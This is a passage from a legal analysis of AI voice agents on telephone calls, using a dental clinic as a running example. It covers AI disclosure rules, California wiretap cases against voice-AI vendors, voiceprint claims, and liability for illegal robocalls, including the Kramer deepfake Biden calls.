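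Disclosure during the call largely avoids this problem because the operator only has to add a sentence to the agent's opening. The FCC also has stronger legal authority to require it. Saunders and Carter argued that the FCC could define "prior express consent" to mean informed consent to AI calls, but a court could reject that definition as too far from the phrase's ordinary meaning, as the Eleventh Circuit did with the one-to-one rule. To require disclosure during the call, the FCC can use its separate power to set "technical and procedural standards" for systems that transmit artificial-voice messages.

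### What happens when an agent discloses

A field experiment suggests that businesses have a strong reason not to volunteer that a caller is a machine. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a highly structured sales call from either a chatbot or a human. When customers were not told, the chatbot sold as much as proficient staff and four times as much as inexperienced staff. When it disclosed before the conversation that it was a chatbot, purchases fell by about 80%.

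Customers who knew they were talking to software were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Disclosing later in the call reduced sales less, so a business free to choose when to disclose will be tempted to wait. A disclosure rule therefore needs to specify when in the call the agent must disclose.

The experiment predates today's voice agents, and people may since have become more comfortable with AI. It also measured purchases, not whether customers made better decisions. Disclosure might provoke a much smaller reaction in an appointment reminder, because the patient already wants the appointment. Still, the size of the effect makes it hard to argue that customers don't care whether the caller is human.

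### State laws that may reach a telephone agent

The table compares four state laws with the EU's rule. None prescribes exact words.

| Law | Trigger | What the person must be told | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's bot law | Using a bot online to deceive someone about its identity, in order to make a sale or influence a vote | That it is a bot | Up to $2,500 per violation under the state's unfair-competition law |
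| California's telephone rule | Calling with equipment that can dial automatically and play a recording | Who is calling and why, and whether the recording uses an AI voice | Violating a utilities commission requirement is a crime |
| Utah | A customer asks, or a licensed professional uses AI in a high-risk interaction | That they are dealing with generative AI | Up to $2,500 per violation |
| Maine | A chatbot could lead a reasonable consumer to think it is human | That it is not human | Those for an unfair trade practice |
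| EU AI Act, Article 50 | An AI system interacts directly with people, unless its nature is obvious | That they are dealing with AI | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

California's bot law probably does not cover telephone calls. LegiList's *AB 410* (2025) quotes the law's definition of a bot as "an automated online account", and the bill text published by CalMatters defines "online" as appearing on a public website or application. A voice on a phone line appears on neither. The law also requires an intent to mislead, which DLA Piper (2026) gives as one reason the law is narrower than similar laws elsewhere. A bill to expand it stalled in committee in August 2025, according to the California Legislature's *AB 410* (2025).

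California's other law, *Public Utilities Code section 2874* (Public.Law), was written for telephones. It lets an "automatic dialing-announcing device" operate only after an "unrecorded, natural voice" has identified the business and asked whether the person consents to hear a recording. Since January 2025, the human caller must also tell the person if the recording uses an AI voice.

It is unclear whether a voice agent counts as such a device, because it may never play a "prerecorded message". But a California State Assembly analysis shows that the definition depends on what the equipment can do, and many platforms can play a stored greeting or leave a recorded voicemail. If a court applied the rule to agents, a person would have to start every call, like the receptionist in the *Howard* example. The clinic's reminders would probably be exempt anyway, because the same part of the code excludes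 calls to existing customers that do not use random or sequential dialling.

Utah law imposes two disclosure duties. The first is to tell customers that they are dealing with AI if they ask, and MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs* explains that a 2025 amendment extended this duty to any supplier that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction. The clinic's agent must therefore tell the truth if the patient asks, "Am I talking to a real person?" The second duty requires some licensed professionals to disclose the AI without being asked, at the start of any spoken conversation. An agent that only moves appointments probably does not trigger this duty, but one that asks about symptoms and gives advice might.

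A duty to disclose when asked protects only people who already suspect that they are talking to a machine. Maine's law is better because it requires a business to disclose whenever a reasonable consumer could mistake the chatbot for a person, and its definition of a chatbot includes spoken communication. But the law does not specify when or how often the business must disclose, according to *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*. A business could try to wait until the end of a sales call, although telling customers after they have agreed to buy would hardly prevent the confusion the law is aimed at.

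According to DLA Piper, New Jersey requires a bot to be disclosed at the start of any interaction about the sale or advertising of merchandise or real estate. That would apply to an agent selling used cars, but not to one confirming a check-up. Given the wording in California, an operator should check how New Jersey defines a bot before assuming that the law covers calls.

Many newer laws are aimed at chatbots rather than telephone agents. *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counts 11 states that had passed chatbot laws by June 2026, with broadly similar rules on disclosure, safety and the protection of minors. New York's law, for example, covers AI companions and requires repeated reminders that the user is not talking to a human (Cooley, *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads*, 2025). An AI dental receptionist is not a companion, so its operator has to check each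 law's definitions to see whether they cover it.

### The European rule

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act puts the main duty on the company that develops an AI system or markets it under its own name. For the clinic's agent, this would usually be the voice-AI platform. The company must design the system so that people are clearly told, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with AI. The duty does not apply if this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. As synthetic voices improve, fewer telephone agents will be able to rely on that exception.

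Businesses that use AI to create deepfakes, including audio that imitates a real person, have a separate duty to disclose them. A European clinic that cloned its dentist's voice would have to disclose this itself. The Act therefore treats cloned voices separately, as the American consumer groups wanted, but it does not require specific consent to AI calls.

The EU amended the Act just before these duties took effect. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reported the political agreement on the amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review. The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and gave providers of some existing systems a few more months to add machine-readable marks to synthetic content. It did not postpone the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI, which has applied since 2 August.

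An agent that opens with "This is the AI assistant for Elm Street Dental" should satisfy the law in Utah, Maine and the EU. It would not satisfy California's telephone rule where that applies, because a synthetic voice cannot make the required announcement.

### Could Washington override the state laws?

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against "onerous" state AI laws. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), directs the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may unconstitutionally force AI developers or users to disclose information. It also directs the FCC chairman to open a proceeding on a federal "reporting and disclosure standard for AI models" that would override conflicting state laws.

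*FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says* (Roy, 2025) reports that the chairman, Brendan Carr, quickly announced that the FCC would start considering federal AI standards. He later told a questioner that the agency was "open-minded on where that goes", according to FedScoop. The standard might not affect telephone calls, because a rule about what developers must report on their models could coexist with a state rule about what a clinic must tell its patients.

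The FCC had already raised the idea of overriding state AI laws in two proceedings on obstacles to building networks. EPIC (2026) replied that Congress had not given the FCC that power. Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption* quotes the attorneys general as arguing that none of the state laws they discussed was "remotely related to limiting the entry or operation of telecommunications networks". The argument is convincing for a law on software that sets rents, but less so for one on telephone calls, which the FCC regulates. Even for calls, the TCPA preserves state laws that prohibit artificial-voice messages or set stricter rules for calls within the state.

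In a statement it proposed in July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) offered a different theory, that federal law overrides state laws to the extent that they conflict with the federal ban on deceptive business practices. The statement targeted Colorado's AI law, which the FTC accused of making companies alter their models' output for ideological reasons. The theory applies poorly to laws that require an agent to disclose that it is a machine, because that disclosure is true and prevents deception.

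None of these measures is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) pointed out in late November. The leading bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve state rules for businesses that use AI, so a duty on the clinic to disclose its agent should survive. A duty on the voice-AI platform could be harder to classify, because a platform may develop some of its own software and also use another company's model. Democrat Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, now wants to keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law would.

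## What law applies when an agent answers the phone?

When a patient calls the dental clinic and a voice agent answers, the main legal risk comes from wiretap law. The TCPA's limits on artificial voices apply to whoever makes the call, which here is the patient. Wiretap law matters because the agent has to capture the patient's speech to reply, and that speech usually goes to a company the patient has never heard of. In California, a caller who didn't agree to this may be able to sue. Judges there have let several such lawsuits against AI vendors continue, without deciding that the vendors broke the law.

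### When the caller starts the contact

In *Howard*, the Ninth Circuit tied the TCPA's limits on artificial voices to how a call begins. A patient who phones a clinic has chosen to start the call, even if they didn't expect a machine to answer.

In 2026, a federal court in New York dismissed a TCPA claim against Delta Airlines over texts from its virtual assistant. According to TCPAWorld's *DELTA STICKS THE LANDING*, Sait Kurmangaliyev texted Delta to cancel a flight and get a refund. The assistant told him no refund was available, then asked him to rate his experience from one to five. He replied "STOP", which the software didn't recognise, and it repeated the question. The judge reasoned that text messages have no audible voice and that Kurmangaliyev had given no facts to suggest that Delta used an autodialler. The judge also took into account that he had contacted Delta first.

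The ruling applies to telephone calls only by analogy. The clinic's agent has an audible voice, so the clinic would have to rely on the simpler argument that the patient made the call.

The TCPA's limits apply again when the agent dials out. If a patient hangs up while waiting and the agent calls back, the clinic is making a new call with an artificial voice. A patient who pressed a key to request the callback has probably consented to it, but a missed call alone is poor evidence of consent. If a prankster spoofs a stranger's number and asks for a callback, the agent will call someone who never consented.

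Transferring the patient to a receptionist doesn't start a new call to the patient. But if the agent rings the on-call dentist's mobile to say that a patient is waiting, it is using an artificial voice to call a mobile, so the clinic should get the dentist's consent in advance.

### Whose consent does a recording need?

Under the federal Wiretap Act, one party's consent is generally enough, so the clinic could agree on its own to let the voice-AI platform listen. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes an exception to this rule for people who intercept a call to commit a separate crime or civil wrong. The plaintiff in *Chamberlain v. Granola*, a case about software that transcribes meetings, argues that violating California's stricter law is such a wrong. If courts accept this argument, many violations of California law could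 become federal violations too.

California requires everyone on a call to consent to any wiretapping or recording. Its Invasion of Privacy Act, adopted in 1967, makes doing either without authorisation a crime and lets injured people sue, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 690 (Caballero)* (2026). Squire Patton Boggs' *Extra Large PII-zza* (2025) puts the damages at $5,000 or more per violation, so 200 violations could cost at least $1 million. A clinic in another state may face claims from patients who ring from California.

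Three sections of the act are relevant to voice agents, whether they answer calls or place them.

| | Section 631 | Section 632 | Section 632.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Tapping a line, or learning what people say while the call is in progress | Eavesdropping on a call or recording it | Recording a call between certain kinds of phone |
| Must the call be confidential? | No | Yes | No |
| Who can violate it | An outsider, or a business that helps one | Anyone, including a party to the call | Anyone, including a party to the call |

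Section 631 has four clauses. The first forbids intentionally tapping a telephone line. The second forbids wilfully reading or trying to learn the contents of a communication in transit without the consent of all parties. Most of the argument about voice agents concerns this clause. The third forbids using information obtained either way. The fourth covers anyone who helps, which could include a clinic that hires the platform.

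Section 632 protects a call if one party reasonably expects that nobody is overhearing or recording it. Section 632.7 has no such test, but it lists five pairings of landline, cellular and cordless phones. In June 2026, federal magistrate judge Laurel Beeler ruled in *Guerra v. Papa John's* that both ends of the call must use a listed phone. The Daily Journal's *Federal judge limits California call-recording law to traditional phones* (2026) reports that Papa John's call centre used internet calling on computers. Beeler held that the computers were not "landline telephones" despite their wired connections, and ended the claim without a trial.

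A voice agent runs on a server, so under *Guerra*, section 632.7 would rarely apply to one. The plaintiffs called this a loophole, and the result is odd. The section could require a clinic to get consent to record a receptionist on an old desk phone but not to record an agent that answers the same number. Beeler replied that California's legislature had dealt with internet calling elsewhere and could have done so here. Other judges don't have to follow this ruling, and it doesn't affect sections 631 and 632.

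### Is the vendor a tool or an eavesdropper?

Section 631 exempts the parties to a call because people cannot eavesdrop on their own conversations. The Ninth Circuit confirmed this in a 2025 case described in Crowell & Moring's *Ninth Circuit Affirms that CIPA Only Applies to Third-Party Eavesdropping*. The clinic is a party, but judges disagree about whether the exemption also covers a company whose software handles the call.

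The analysis starts from two older California cases. In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), a man taped his own phone call and later played the recording to other people, and the court found no violation. In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a woman had someone secretly listen to her call with her former husband. The California Supreme Court held that this could violate the law, and added that the unannounced listener could be a person or a "mechanical device".

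The extension test, from *Graham v. Noom* (2021), treats a vendor that only captures and stores data for its client like the tape recorder in *Rogers*. The capability test, from *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), treats a vendor as a third party if it can use the data for its own purposes, whether or not it does. The judge in *Javier* reasoned that the second clause of section 631 forbids listening and the third forbids using what one hears, so requiring proof of use under the second would make the third redundant.

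That is a sound reading of the clauses, but "capable" is very broad, since almost any company that holds readable recordings could technically use them for something else. The extension test has the opposite weakness, because callers can't see whether a company is keeping its promise to only store their words.

### The cases against Google and ConverseNow

*Ambriz v. Google, LLC* concerns Google's Cloud Contact Center AI, which can talk to callers itself or assist human staff. Misael Ambriz alleged that Google had used it to wiretap his call to Verizon's customer service. In June 2024, the judge dismissed the original complaint but let him amend it. Top Class Actions (2025) reports that the complaint was dismissed because of an exemption for telephone companies and their agents.

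On 10 February 2025, the judge allowed an amended complaint to proceed. According to Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025), the judge applied the capability test and inferred the capability from Google's terms of service, which gave Google a conditional right to use the data. The judge thought it would be "illogical" for Google to reserve a right to do something it couldn't do.

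Google's latest defence is that callers consented. In June 2026, it asked the judge to dismiss a third amended complaint, arguing that Verizon, Home Depot, Uber and Discover had told callers that outside service providers record and assist with calls. MLex's *Google says amended US complaint in wiretap case still fails* (2026) adds that Google says it requires its customers to give such notices. In August, the plaintiffs replied that Google cannot derive consent from those companies' policies, according to MLex's *Google must face amended US claims in wiretap case, plaintiffs say* (2026). A decision on this point could show clinics how specific a notice has to be.

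The second case is closer to the clinic's situation. Eliza Taylor called a Domino's in Delano, California, and heard an automated voice say, "Thank you for calling Domino's." She ordered a delivery and gave her name, address and credit card details. She says she didn't know the voice belonged to an agent from ConverseNow, whose software takes restaurant orders in 43 states. ConverseNow said on its website that processing millions of conversations helped its "self-learning system" improve.

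In August 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc* (2025). Judge Susan Illston adopted the capability test and relied on ConverseNow's statements that it used calls to improve its products. ConverseNow argued that it was a party to the call because Domino's had routed the call to its servers, but Illston answered that callers thought they were talking to Domino's. On section 632, ConverseNow argued that there was no privacy interest in pizza toppings. Illston found that the call could be confidential because it included Taylor's card details.

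ConverseNow's argument that it was a party to the call deserves more attention than it got. In *Ribas*, a third person listened while two others talked. Taylor talked only to ConverseNow's agent, so if the agent was an outsider, it is hard to say who was on the other end. One could answer that the agent spoke for Domino's while ConverseNow kept a copy for itself. That explains why training on the calls seems objectionable, but it is a better reason to treat ConverseNow as an outsider if it actually used the data than if it merely could have.

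In both cases, the judge refused to dismiss the claims early but did not find that the company had wiretapped anyone. To win, the plaintiffs would still have to prove what the software did and that they hadn't consented.

### Where the courts stand in 2026

The capability test has gained support in disputes about phone calls. Illston cited a Washington case over Amazon's call-centre software, in which the judge also relied on terms that allowed Amazon to use customers' conversations to improve its AI. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) reports that a federal judge in San Diego adopted the test in November 2025 in *Valencia v. Invoca*, a case about software that analyses calls to businesses.

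Decisions that favour vendors mostly involve website chats. In several, judges dismissed claims because the plaintiffs hadn't alleged that the vendor used the chats for anything except serving its client. In *Gutierrez v. Converse*, the Ninth Circuit ruled for Converse in July 2025 because the evidence showed, at most, that a vendor could read a customer's messages, not that it had read them in transit (Mayer Brown, 2025). That reasoning may help voice-AI platforms less, because an agent must process a caller's words during the call to answer.

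Some defendants argue instead that the plaintiff has not suffered the concrete harm that federal courts require. After a Ninth Circuit ruling that routine website tracking did not cause such harm, *The Collapse of Capability Theory* (2025) predicts that this argument could end the capability test. Google won a dismissal on similar grounds in July 2026 in *Thele*, a case about AI features in Gmail and other products, because the plaintiffs hadn't identified any personal information that the AI had accessed. They have since amended their complaint. A caller who read out a card number would find it easier to show concrete harm.

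Vendors have fared better under federal wiretap law. In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, a patient said that her dentist's administrative company had used RingCentral's AI phone service to transcribe and analyse calls without telling her. An Illinois federal judge dismissed the case in January 2026 because the Wiretap Act exempts communication providers acting in the ordinary course of business. Cahoy (2026), in *Use of AI Call Center Without Consent Not a Federal Wiretap Violation*, notes that the judge treated refining the AI with call data as at least incidental to the service. In *Taylor*, a similar use of calls was one reason the vendor counted as a third party.

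The clinic should be careful about relying on *Lisota*. Both sides agreed that RingCentral was a communication provider, but a platform that supplies only agent software may not be one. The judge also did not decide who counts as a "party" when a call passes through several companies. In addition, California has its own law.

A lawsuit filed in July 2026, *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, tests whether the usual recording notice is enough. A woman called a Chipotle restaurant and heard that the call "will be recorded". She says the notice didn't reveal that another company's agent was answering, taking her card details and keeping the conversation to improve its AI. Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis (2026) report in *The Wave Continues to Build* that the call allegedly reached SoundHound's servers before any human greeting.

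She sued in state court and made no federal claims. Bleicher and Landis think she did this to keep the case there, where the rules on harm can be looser. State judges are also free to disagree with *Guerra*, which could save her claim under section 632.7.

Nixon Peabody's *California Legislature Passes SB 690* (2026) explains that the final bill only removes private lawsuits over devices that record phone numbers and similar data, a claim that people often bring over website tracking. The legislature had considered exempting commercial uses from sections 631, 632 and 632.7, which plaintiffs rely on most, but the bill leaves those sections unchanged.

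### Voiceprints in Illinois

A voiceprint is a set of measurements that can identify a person by their voice. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to notify people in writing and get their written consent before collecting their voiceprints. Three Illinois residents accuse Domino's and ConverseNow of doing neither, according to *Domino's Illegally Captures Illinois Customers' Voiceprints During Calls, Class Action Says*.

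An agent can take an order without a voiceprint, because transcribing speech doesn't require knowing who is speaking. The plaintiffs will therefore have to prove that the software did more than transcribe. The same issue arose in a case against Meta over recordings of Messenger users. In June 2026, a federal judge in California let that case continue because the two sides still disputed whether Meta had obtained the plaintiff's voice in a way that could identify her (Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*).

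The risk is much clearer if the clinic uses patients' voices to verify their identity. A spoken notice at the start of the call would not meet the requirement for written consent, so the clinic would have to get consent beforehand, for example on its registration form.

### Setting up the clinic's line

The clinic's own phone system should play a notice before connecting the caller to the platform. Loeb & Loeb's *Defeating the CIPA Call-Recording Wave* (2026), written for companies defending these cases, recommends a recording notice that callers can't skip, before any employee or vendor joins the line. If the agent gives the notice, the platform has already received the call by the time the caller hears it.

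Farley and Saladrigas warn that a standard "this call may be recorded" may not be enough when another company analyses the call as it happens. The clinic could say:

"You're about to speak to an AI assistant. Our provider, Acme Voice, will record and transcribe the call. To speak to our staff instead, press zero."

This notice also discloses the AI at the start of the call. A patient who hears it and stays on the line has probably consented, because California law allows consent to be implied from the circumstances (Charfoos, Reed and Chaskes, 2026, *AI Transcription Tools*). If the patient presses zero, the platform should drop out of the call completely, because it would still be listening if only the recording were switched off.

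The clinic also needs a reliable record that the notice played. In two California lawsuits over AI tools that take notes during medical visits, patients say the notes falsely recorded that they had consented. The phone system should therefore log the notice automatically, so the clinic doesn't depend on a language model's summary of the call.

The capability test makes the platform's contract important evidence. Charfoos and colleagues advise limiting vendors to the client's own purposes and forbidding them to train AI on the data without explicit consent. For the clinic, the contract should say that:

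- the platform may use recordings, transcripts and any data derived from them only to run the clinic's line, not to train or improve its products
- the same limits bind every company the platform sends the audio or text to, including suppliers of speech recognition and language models
- the platform will not create voiceprints unless the clinic asks it to and has the patient's written consent
- the platform will delete the data after a fixed period, or sooner if the clinic asks.

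If the platform plans to train on the calls anyway, the notice should disclose this, and patients should be able to refuse and still book an appointment.

A ban on training may not satisfy a judge who considers only what the platform is technically able to do, but it would deprive a plaintiff of the kind of evidence that hurt Google, whose terms reserved a right to use the data. The clinic should also read the platform's website and privacy policy before signing. A patient's lawyer can quote any statement there that the platform learns from every call, even if the clinic's contract contradicts it.

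## Who is liable when an agent makes an illegal call?

The operator is usually liable, because it decides whom to call and why. The voice-AI platform can be liable too if it knew about the illegal calls and helped with them. Lead sellers, model developers and telephone providers are harder to sue under the TCPA, although telephone providers have duties under other laws. No court appears to have decided who is responsible when the software chose the number.

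### Who counts as the caller?

A company initiates a call if it takes the steps necessary to physically place it, or if it is so involved that it should be held responsible anyway. The FCC set out this test, which National Law Review's *NEW HAMPSHIRE DEEPFAKE SCANDAL TCPA LAWSUIT* (2025) summarises, in a 2013 ruling on telemarketing for the satellite TV company Dish Network. A company that initiates an illegal call has what lawyers call direct liability.

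The first half of the test is hard to apply to software. Read literally, "physically place" describes the platform better than the dental clinic, because the platform's server sends the request for each call.

In *Saunders v. Dyck-O'Neal*, a debt collector argued that it was not liable for "ringless" voicemails, which are meant to reach a person's inbox without a normal ring, because the platform it used, VoApps, had sent them. According to TCPAWorld's *NOT MINIMAL*, a federal judge in Michigan rejected this argument in February 2025 because Dyck-O'Neal had chosen the message and supplied the phone numbers, the caller ID and the time. A clinic that uploads a patient list and writes the agent's instructions makes much the same choices.

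A lead seller is usually not directly liable, because it sells the contact details and someone else makes the call. TCPAWorld observes that these sellers tend to "get off easy" while their customers get sued. But if the lead seller's own voice agent calls people first and transfers the interested ones to a buyer, the lead seller is the caller.

The *Dish* test has been less secure since *McLaughlin*, the 2025 Supreme Court decision that lets trial judges reject the FCC's readings of the TCPA. The second half of the test looks more vulnerable than the first, because in ordinary English a company can be heavily involved in a call without having made it.

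### When a business is liable for someone else's calls

A business that didn't make a call can still be liable for one that somebody made on its behalf. This is vicarious liability, and the FCC said in *Dish* that the ordinary law of agency governs it. An "agent" in that law is a person or company, not a piece of software. There are three routes:

- Actual agency: the business authorised the caller to act for it and had the right to control how the caller worked.
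- Apparent authority: the business's own conduct led the person called to believe, reasonably, that the caller was acting for it.
- Ratification: the business knew what the caller had done and accepted the benefits.

Suppose the clinic hires a marketing firm whose voice agent offers tooth whitening to strangers. If the clinic approves the script and controls the campaign, the people called have a good case for actual agency. If it lets the firm introduce itself as Elm Street Dental, they can argue apparent authority. If the clinic finds out that nobody consented to the calls but keeps taking the bookings, it has probably ratified the calls.

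The person called still has to connect the caller to the business. In *Ortega v. Powur*, a Texas man said he had received several calls selling solar products, although he was on the Do Not Call list and had asked the callers to stop. Faegre Drinker's *W.D. Texas Dismisses TCPA Claims at Pleading Stage* (2026) reports that a federal judge dismissed his claims in March 2026 because he had not plausibly shown that the unidentified telemarketers worked for Powur. Judges more often decide this after both sides have exchanged evidence. An early dismissal is hard on someone called by "Lisa" from a spoofed number, because only the companies' records could show who hired her.

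Vicarious liability is less vulnerable to *McLaughlin* than the *Dish* test is, because courts normally assume that Congress writes laws with the ordinary rules of agency in mind. It can make the clinic liable for its marketing firm's calls, but it rarely makes a platform or model developer liable for the clinic's calls, because they work for the clinic, not the other way round.

### The fake Biden calls

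The New Hampshire robocalls of January 2024 show how several of these theories can apply to the same calls. The calls played a recording rather than using a conversational voice agent, but the chain of companies was similar to the clinic's.

Steve Kramer was a political consultant who said he had worked on campaigns in 38 states. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), he sent a script to an acquaintance, a street magician, on 20 January, three days before New Hampshire's presidential primary. The magician used ElevenLabs software to record it in an imitation of President Biden's voice. Kramer's father paid the magician $150. The recording urged Democrats to save their votes for the general election: "Your vote makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday."

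Kramer then chose to display a number belonging to Kathleen Sullivan, a former chair of the state's Democratic Party who was helping to run a campaign to write in Biden's name on the ballot. He had found the number in campaign-finance filings. He told investigators that he wanted a New Hampshire number because people there would be more likely to answer.

Kramer hired Voice Broadcasting, a company that plays recorded messages to lists of people, to make the calls. He sent it the recording, the voters' numbers, the caller ID to show and the hours for calling. With his permission, the company added a sentence telling people to ring Sullivan's number if they wanted no more calls. Voice Broadcasting used the equipment of Life Corporation, which was under the same ownership, and had made 9,581 calls by 7:12 on Sunday evening.

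Lingo Telecom originated 3,978 of those calls and wrongly gave them A-level attestation. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) says this made other telephone companies less likely to block the calls or flag them as suspicious. Investigators traced the calls from Lingo back to Life, then Voice Broadcasting and finally Kramer.

In September 2024, the FCC fined Kramer, who had not answered the charges, $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act. It had proposed a $2 million fine for Lingo, but Lingo settled in August 2024 for $1 million and a plan for complying with the signing rules, as Telecompetitor (2024) reported. Inside Global Tech (2024) points out that the FCC accused neither of them of breaking the TCPA's limits on robocalls. The agency therefore did not have to argue about who had initiated the calls. The Truth in Caller ID Act covers anyone who *causes* a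 false caller ID to appear with intent to defraud or harm, and the signing rules apply to a provider regardless of who the caller is.

New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer. A jury acquitted him in June 2025 of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

### What the civil suit decided

In March 2024, the League of Women Voters and three people who received the calls sued under the TCPA, the Voting Rights Act and New Hampshire election law. The defendants eventually included Kramer, Voice Broadcasting, Life and Lingo.

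Voice Broadcasting and Life asked the court to dismiss the claims, arguing that they had not "initiated" the calls, although Life had told the FCC that Voice Broadcasting "initiated 9,581 calls" using Life's equipment. In March 2025, the judge assumed without deciding that neither company had physically placed the calls, but still let the claims continue. According to the National Law Review article, Voice Broadcasting had allegedly helped refine the message and suggested the false opt-out, and Life had allegedly provided the means of delivery. The judge quoted FCC guidance that calling platforms cannot simply "blame their customers" if they knowingly allow illegal use.

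The companies also argued that political calls to home landlines need no consent. The judge replied that such calls must still offer a working way to opt out, and giving out Sullivan's personal number plainly did not provide one.

Voice-AI platforms should take the ruling seriously, but it has limits. The judge decided only that the allegations, if true, would be enough. The ruling also relied on FCC guidance that *McLaughlin* made easier to reject three months later. The two companies settled, so the court will not rule further on them. It approved the agreement on 29 May 2025, according to Free Speech For People's *Court-Approved Settlement Resolves League of Women Voters’ Robocall Lawsuit* (2025).

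Lingo had argued that it was "a victim of the scheme, not a participant", in the words of Law360's *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire et al v. Kramer*. On the day of the March ruling, the two sides agreed to end the claims against Lingo, so no judge decided whether a provider that originates and signs spoofed calls can be liable for them under the TCPA.

In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), a magistrate judge found Kramer liable for the acts of his agents, Voice Broadcasting and Life, although he had not dialled the numbers himself. This is a simple case of vicarious liability, but it is not a strong precedent because Kramer ignored the lawsuit. A defendant who fails to appear concedes the facts alleged against him, and nobody argued the other side.

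The magistrate judge recommended awarding each plaintiff $500 under the TCPA and $2,000 under state law, tripled to $7,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly. All three plaintiffs had realised the voice was fake and voted anyway, so liability did not depend on the call deceiving them or keeping them from voting. Kramer's acquittal made no difference because the civil claims rested on other laws and had a lower standard of proof.

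The district judge adopted the recommendation in November 2025. He also barred Kramer from running another "deceptive and coercive robocall campaign" to frighten voters, according to Free Speech For People's *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Kramer*. Kramer told the Associated Press that he would not pay the $22,500.

| Party | Part in the calls | Legal theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
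| Kramer | Planned and ordered them | Spoofing with intent to defraud and harm | $6 million FCC fine |
| Kramer | | State criminal charges | Acquitted |
| Kramer | | Vicarious liability under the TCPA, plus voting and election laws | $22,500 judgment and a court ban |
| Voice Broadcasting and Life | Placed the calls and supplied the equipment | Close involvement under the TCPA, plus voting and election laws | Settled after the judge refused to dismiss |
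| Lingo | Originated and signed 3,978 calls | Wrong attestations under FCC rules | $1 million settlement |
| Lingo | | The same civil claims | Dismissed by agreement |
| ElevenLabs | Its software produced the voice | None in the civil suit | Not a defendant |

### Does Section 230 protect a platform?

Section 230 is a 1996 law that generally stops people from suing an online service as the publisher of something another person wrote. TCPAWorld mentions that a different ringless voicemail platform used it to escape TCPA liability, and asks why Dyck-O'Neal did not raise it. It probably wouldn't have helped, because Dyck-O'Neal was a customer of a voicemail platform and had itself chosen the message.

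The Section 230 defence is stronger for a platform that only delivers its customers' recordings. A voice-AI platform would find it harder to use, because Section 230 does not protect a company from liability for content it helped create, and the agent generates its sentences during the call. Voice Broadcasting would have had a similar problem with the sentence it added.

A patient could also argue that Section 230 does not apply to the claim. The TCPA's ban applies regardless of what the artificial voice says, so a claim under it need not treat the platform as a publisher.

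### Can someone sue the model developer?

The complaint in *Lowry v. OpenAI* seeks to hold a model developer directly liable for messages its customers send, according to National Law Review's *OPENAI LIABLE FOR ROBOCALLS/TEXTS* (2025). William Lowry, a consumer in Virginia, received text messages from Fresh Start Group, which allegedly used OpenAI's technology and numbers from Twilio. The complaint proposes a class of everyone in the United States who was on the Do Not Call list and received a marketing message that was generated on an OpenAI platform and that OpenAI had no consent to send.

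That article, by a lawyer at a firm that defends companies, puts the theoretical exposure at over a trillion dollars. The figure is little more than a guess, because it starts from the writer's impression of how many calls and texts use OpenAI's models. The article also says that the case faces "massive hurdles" but might have merit if Lowry can show that OpenAI knew, or should have known, that people were constantly using its products to break the law. No ruling in the case appears to have been published.

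OpenAI's simplest defence is that it did not initiate the texts. Unless the evidence shows otherwise, Fresh Start Group decided whom to contact and what to sell, as Dyck-O'Neal did. Vicarious liability is hard to argue, because OpenAI did not hire Fresh Start Group to send messages for it. Lowry's best argument therefore rests on the second half of the *Dish* test, but a company that supplies a general-purpose model is much less involved in the message than Voice Broadcasting, which allegedly edited one.

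OpenAI can also rely on the Seventh Circuit's view that a text is not a "telephone call" under the Do Not Call provisions. Hogan Lovells reported that a federal judge in Georgia took the same view in February 2026, in a case about texts from 1-800-Flowers. But in April, a judge in Arizona rejected it in the case of a man who said he had received 350 texts from a convenience store chain and a mobile marketing company, according to Orrick's *Court rejects argument that Telephone Consumer Protection Act does not cover text* (2026). The defence would not be available for voice calls, so voice-agent developers would learn very little from an OpenAI win on this ground.

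The proposed class is another weakness because it would combine messages from a huge number of unrelated businesses, some of which had valid consent. The court would have to determine which businesses had consent, and OpenAI may not know which of its customers' outputs became text messages.

### When a provider keeps carrying illegal calls

Telephone companies carry billions of calls without knowing what people say on them, so treating every provider as the maker of every call it carries would be unreasonable. The FCC has said that intermediate carriers can sometimes be liable for "making" calls, but a 2025 National Law Review article lists this among the FCC positions now open to challenge.

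The case against Avid Telecom relies on what the provider allegedly knew. About 50 state attorneys general sued the company, its owner Michael Lansky and its vice president Stacey Reeves in May 2023. *Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona, 2024) sets out their allegations. Avid sold service to callers and to other providers. It carried more than 55 million calls to Arizona numbers for one customer, as part of a campaign of deceptive robocalls about car warranties. In February 2021, another company warned Reeves that Avid was sending calls that impersonated the tax authorities. Over the next two years, she received at least nine traceback notices about calls to Arizona numbers.

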